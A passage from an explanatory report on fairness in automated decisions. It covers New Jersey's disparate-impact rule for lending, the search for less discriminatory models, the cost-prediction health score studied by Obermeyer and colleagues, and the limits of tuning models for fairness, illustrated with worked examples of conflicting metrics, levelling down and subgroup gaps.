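States can impose their own duties. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025 that covers home lending, among other things. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026, and no judge had ruled as of the next day (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

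According to the association, the New Jersey rule does not require an applicant to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. In housing and home lending, it also requires the business to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. If that reading is right, a record of a serious search would help a lender, but even a very long search would not prove that no such alternative existed.

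*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to search for less discriminatory models. According to the paper, such alternatives are likely to exist in nearly all cases where a model has a disparate impact, because equally accurate models can treat groups differently. Plaintiffs are poorly placed to find them because, unlike lenders, they don't already have the data and the model.

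Relman Colfax, the monitor at Upstart, found there and elsewhere that alternatives often score worse than the existing model, because the lender has already optimised that model for the same measure. Good alternatives may still exist, but a limited search may not find one that matches the existing model's accuracy.

Cost is one of the main objections. The mortgage bankers say that every member lending in New Jersey must now pay to check its underwriting, pricing and servicing for uneven results. Citing operational costs, Upstart planned to use its newest bias-reduction method only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, and a more traditional search when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. Routine testing would probably cost less than the monitorship did, because the safeguards for sharing confidential data with outsiders made the monitor's work much slower.

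The gains are also uncertain, because a smaller gap on validation data may not last and approving more people can harm those who later default. At Upstart, Model 2 predicted default about as well as the existing model. Model 4 missed more of the people who would default, although it wrongly flagged fewer of those who would repay. This makes the case for Model 2 considerably stronger, even though Model 4 narrowed the approval gap more.

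The mortgage bankers' most serious legal objection is that the New Jersey rule pushes lenders to make race-conscious choices, which they say federal law forbids. In the monitor's type of search, the model never receives an applicant's race. The lender uses race, or an estimate of it, only to measure the gap and choose between models. Supporters regard this as ordinary testing for discrimination, while the mortgage bankers object to letting racial results influence the choice at all. The new federal wording may make lenders more cautious because it covers proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging" a group as well as those meant to harm one.

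Keeping race out of the model can also make its risk estimates less accurate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men less profitable than loans to women. It interprets this as a sign that the lender's algorithm favoured Black borrowers and men by misjudging their risk. Adding race and gender to the model could correct the error but would violate fair lending law. A search that only tries to raise approval rates for Black applicants could make the error worse, so a lender also needs to check how well each model predicts repayment within each group.

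## What tuning cannot correct

Suppose a bank has tuned its model with a limit on the gap between groups, and the smaller gap has held up on new data. Before the bank can conclude that the model is fair, it has to assume several more things:

- The labels record what the decision is really about.
- The chosen metric captures the harm.
- A smaller gap leaves someone better off.
- The groups it compared are the ones at risk.
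- It knows people's groups accurately enough to measure the gap, and whoever chose the model reports the results honestly.

Any of these assumptions can be false, and a search over settings gives little warning when one is.

### Predicting the wrong thing

US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The health system automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

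The score did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients, probably in part because Black patients had worse access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how much help Black patients needed.

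To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present this increase as the effect of a better target, but it came from the swaps and not from a retrained model. Retraining had a smaller effect, though still a large one. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target:

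| Training target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Hyperparameter tuning could not have replaced this change, because a search would have scored every configuration by how well it predicted cost. Adding a fairness goal could have made things worse: tuning for equal selection rates would have given fewer Black patients extra help, because the system already selected them at a higher rate than white patients (roughly 4.5% against 2.8%). Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those selected.

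A simpler model might happen to capture less of a false pattern, as the shallow tree did in the postcode example. But the developer could not tell that the model was better without a separate measure of health, and a developer with that measure could train on it directly.

The score's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that kept the same records, inputs and training process but predicted a mix of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

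Weerts and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this kind of measurement error from the data alone. Someone has to know how the records were produced. Arrest records, for example, depend on where the police look for crime. A tuning tool could help by flagging large differences in recorded outcomes between groups, but a person would still have to find the cause.

### Metrics that conflict

Two groups often differ in how many of their members have the favourable outcome. If *p* is that share, then

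selection rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

Suppose a model has the same true positive rate *t* and the same false positive rate *f* in groups A and B. Their selection rates then differ by

(*p*_A − *p*_B) × (*t* − *f*)

If a model has the same true positive rate, *t*, and false positive rate, *f*, for two groups, the difference between the groups' approval rates is *t* − *f* multiplied by the difference between their shares of actual favourable outcomes, such as repaid loans. This is zero only if the groups have the same share of favourable outcomes or *t* equals *f*. In the second case, a lender's model would approve good and bad borrowers equally often, so it would be useless for telling them apart.

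For example, suppose that 100 people from each group apply for loans, and that 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A search finds two configurations:

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved in A | 56 (48 would repay) | 46 (42 would repay) |
| Approved in B | 38 (24 would repay) | 46 (27 would repay) |
| Gap in selection rates | 18 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | 0 | 20 points |
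| Gap in false positive rates | 0 | 17 points |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay, A and B | 86%; 63% | 91%; 59% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |

Tuning for equal selection rates picks configuration 2 and creates a 20-point gap in true positive rates. Tuning for EOD picks configuration 1 and leaves an 18-point gap in selection rates. Under both configurations, an approved borrower from group B is much less likely to repay, so both would be unfair by a third metric.

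The right fairness goal depends partly on why fewer people in group B would repay. If the difference comes from past discrimination, a lender may want equal selection rates even if accuracy falls somewhat. If the records are sound and default seriously harms borrowers, equal error rates may be the better goal. A hyperparameter search cannot determine which goal is right, because the reason for the difference is not in the training data.

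The conflict matters most when gaps are already small, because large gaps can often shrink together. FairRF, the random forest search with flipped protected attributes, optimized only for accuracy and a small gap in selection rates, but d'Aloisio and colleagues found that it had a lower EOD than all the ordinary models in six of eight comparisons. The flipping may account for part of the improvement.

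A model can also bring a fairness metric to zero without preventing any harm. Weerts and colleagues repeat an example in which an employer equalises interview rates for men and women by inviting the least qualified women. The selection rates match, but few of those women are likely to get past the interview. Weerts and colleagues think such an extreme model is unlikely to reach the Pareto frontier, but that milder versions could be hard to notice.

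### Closing the gap by treating one group worse

A hyperparameter search can close a performance gap between two groups by improving the model's results for the worse-served group or by worsening them for the other. Suppose a screening model assesses 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients, and 100 in each group will develop lung cancer.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found among white patients | 85 | 70 | 85 |
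| Cancers found among Black patients | 70 | 70 | 82 |
| False alarms, both groups | 175 | 140 | 247 |
| EOD | 15 points | 0 | 3 points |
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% | 86% |

If the hospital limits EOD to 5 points and then picks the most accurate model, it gets model Y. Compared with model X, model Y finds no more cancers among Black patients and misses 15 more among white patients. Model Z helps Black patients without lowering white patients' chances of a correct diagnosis, but it has lower accuracy, a measure that counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer.

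Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean equalising groups by making some of them worse off. They explain that changing a model's least confident decisions reduces accuracy least. The most accurate way to equalise two groups is therefore usually to change such decisions in both, which raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. They expect the same result if a data scientist tries many designs, sets a limit on the disparity and keeps the most accurate model within it, which is tuning with a fairness constraint.

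The outcome can be worse when a model cannot tell the groups apart. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that the disadvantaged group may then gain nothing. They cite a study of image models by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group. Tuning carries a similar risk, because a depth limit or penalty applies to everyone and may simply make the model cruder.

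Evidence from tables of personal records is less bleak. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight bias-reduction methods on 44 tasks, using datasets such as Adult and COMPAS. The disadvantaged group usually gained, but the advantaged group lost. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose by a large amount, relative to the variation between runs, in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks with one protected attribute. The advantaged group's rate fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5% of those tasks. None of the eight methods was ordinary hyperparameter tuning, which may have a different balance of gains and losses.

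A loss for the advantaged group is sometimes justified. If a bank can make only a fixed number of loans, approving more people from one group means approving fewer from the other. But missing cancers among white patients does not free up anything that Black patients need.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of a maximum gap between groups. If the hospital required a true positive rate of at least 80% in both groups, only model Z would pass. A tuning tool can enforce a minimum as easily as a limit on the gap, so developers can avoid levelling down by changing the goal of the search. They would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

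### Gaps within groups

Developers often compare men with women and, separately, one race with another. A model can pass both comparisons and still treat one combination of race and sex badly. Suppose that these people are all qualified for a loan:

| | Qualified | Approved | True positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| White women | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Black men | 100 | 90 | 90% |
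| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The model approves 70% of men (350 of 500) and 70% of women (350 of 500). It also approves 70% of white applicants (560 of 800) and 70% of Black applicants (140 of 200). EOD is zero by both sex and race, yet the model rejects half of the qualified Black women and only a tenth of the qualified Black men. A search that measures only these two gaps would give this configuration a perfect fairness score.

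Tuning for fairness on one protected attribute can also harm groups defined by another. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reducing bias on one attribute sometimes increased it on others.

A hyperparameter search can directly measure fairness across subgroups defined by combinations of protected attributes. d'Aloisio and colleagues did this on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three datasets with two protected attributes each, by comparing the best- and worst-treated subgroups. They counted how often FairRF and FairHOME, a method designed for such combinations, each produced a solution on the Pareto frontier. FairHOME did not do so more often than FairRF for any pair of performance and fairness metrics.

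This suggests that searching can help at the level of subgroups, but the counts don't measure how large the remaining gaps were. A second measure was an average over the subgroups. Its formula, as printed, averages the selection rates themselves, so a model could improve its score by selecting fewer people from every subgroup.

Adding more attributes soon makes the subgroups too small to measure reliably. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If the test data had 50 qualified people in each subgroup, and the model's true approval rate for qualified people was 90% in every subgroup, the highest and lowest measured rates would still typically differ by about 18 points. Tuning to shrink this difference would mostly fit noise. Weerts and colleagues suggest collecting more records from small groups without overburdening people who are already marginalised. They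 add that it is often hard to predict which subgroups a model will fail.

### Missing group data and selective reporting

To measure any of these gaps, a developer needs to know each person's group, at least in the validation and test data. Some lenders have only an estimate. Suppose two groups are equal in size and the estimate is wrong for a random 20% of people in each. The people labelled A are then 80% group A and 20% group B, and the reverse is true of those labelled B. A real gap of 20 points becomes a measured gap of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, so the model would pass a 15-point limit that it should fail.

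Even with perfect records, a developer who can choose both the configuration and the metric has a lot of freedom over what to report. In the loan example, the lender could advertise configuration 1 as having no gap in error rates, or configuration 2 as having no gap in selection rates. Either claim would be true but would omit the gap that a critic would want to know about.

The size of a claimed reduction in bias also depends on which model is used for comparison. Among the random forests that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues trained on Adult, EOD by sex ranged from 4.8 to 32.3 points. A vendor selling the fairest of these forests could compare it with the least fair one and claim to have cut bias by 85%. Compared with the forest with default hyperparameters, the reduction would be 11%.

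Two developers can even use the same name for different calculations. The average odds difference (AOD) averages the gaps between two groups' true positive rates and false positive rates. The gaps can be absolute, as in the earlier lending example, or signed, as in the formulas that Chen and colleagues and d'Aloisio and colleagues give. If group A's true positive rate is 10 points higher than group B's and its false positive rate is 10 points lower, the absolute version gives 10 points and the signed version gives zero.

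In a comparison by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, one decision tree on Bank Marketing had an EOD of 5.6 points but an AOD of 0.0. If AOD averaged absolute gaps, it would be at least 2.8 points, so either the gaps cancelled out or the table contains an error.

Mittelstadt and colleagues note that fairness reports tend to reduce the groups' rates to a single gap, which hides any loss to the better-treated group. Publishing each group's rate would reveal levelling down. Because a search can automatically record the results of every configuration, a regulator could also ask for the full log and see which models the developer did not choose.

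### What tuning can still do

Tuning is still useful. Developers already tune their models for accuracy, and measuring gaps between groups at the same time takes little extra work. Tuning also works with almost any algorithm or metric. Unlike group-specific cut-offs, it does not require knowing anyone's group when the finished model is used.

Weerts and colleagues see other advantages in automating the search. Software can apply sound testing methods by default, such as keeping test records out of training, and warn users when a group is too small to support a conclusion. It can also find a range of trade-offs quickly, which leaves users more time to examine the data and talk to the people the model will affect.

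Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. A developer might assume that a tool with a fairness option has also picked the right objective, or ignore combinations of race and sex because the tool cannot handle them. One recommendation is to design these tools so that users have to stop and think before they accept a model.

They conclude that fairness cannot be automated, in part because many of the most important decisions come before or after training. Tuning cannot determine whether a city should use machine learning to look for fraud in welfare applications or to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A court that uses a risk score could reduce the harm of false alarms without changing the model, by sending people to a community service programme instead of jail.

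Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own tuning tool, Parfait-ML. They call the input data "arguably the main source" of discrimination and acknowledge that the tool alone "cannot eliminate fairness bugs". They suggest combining it with other methods, but that does not always help. With logistic regression on German Credit, adding exponentiated gradient to Parfait-ML raised EOD from 0.6 to 1.6 points and slightly lowered accuracy.

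Tuning makes more sense when combined with a correction that it cannot make itself. In the health-care case, a developer could first change the prediction target from cost to a measure of illness, and then search for settings that predict illness well for both Black and white patients. Tuning alone would have produced only a better prediction of cost.
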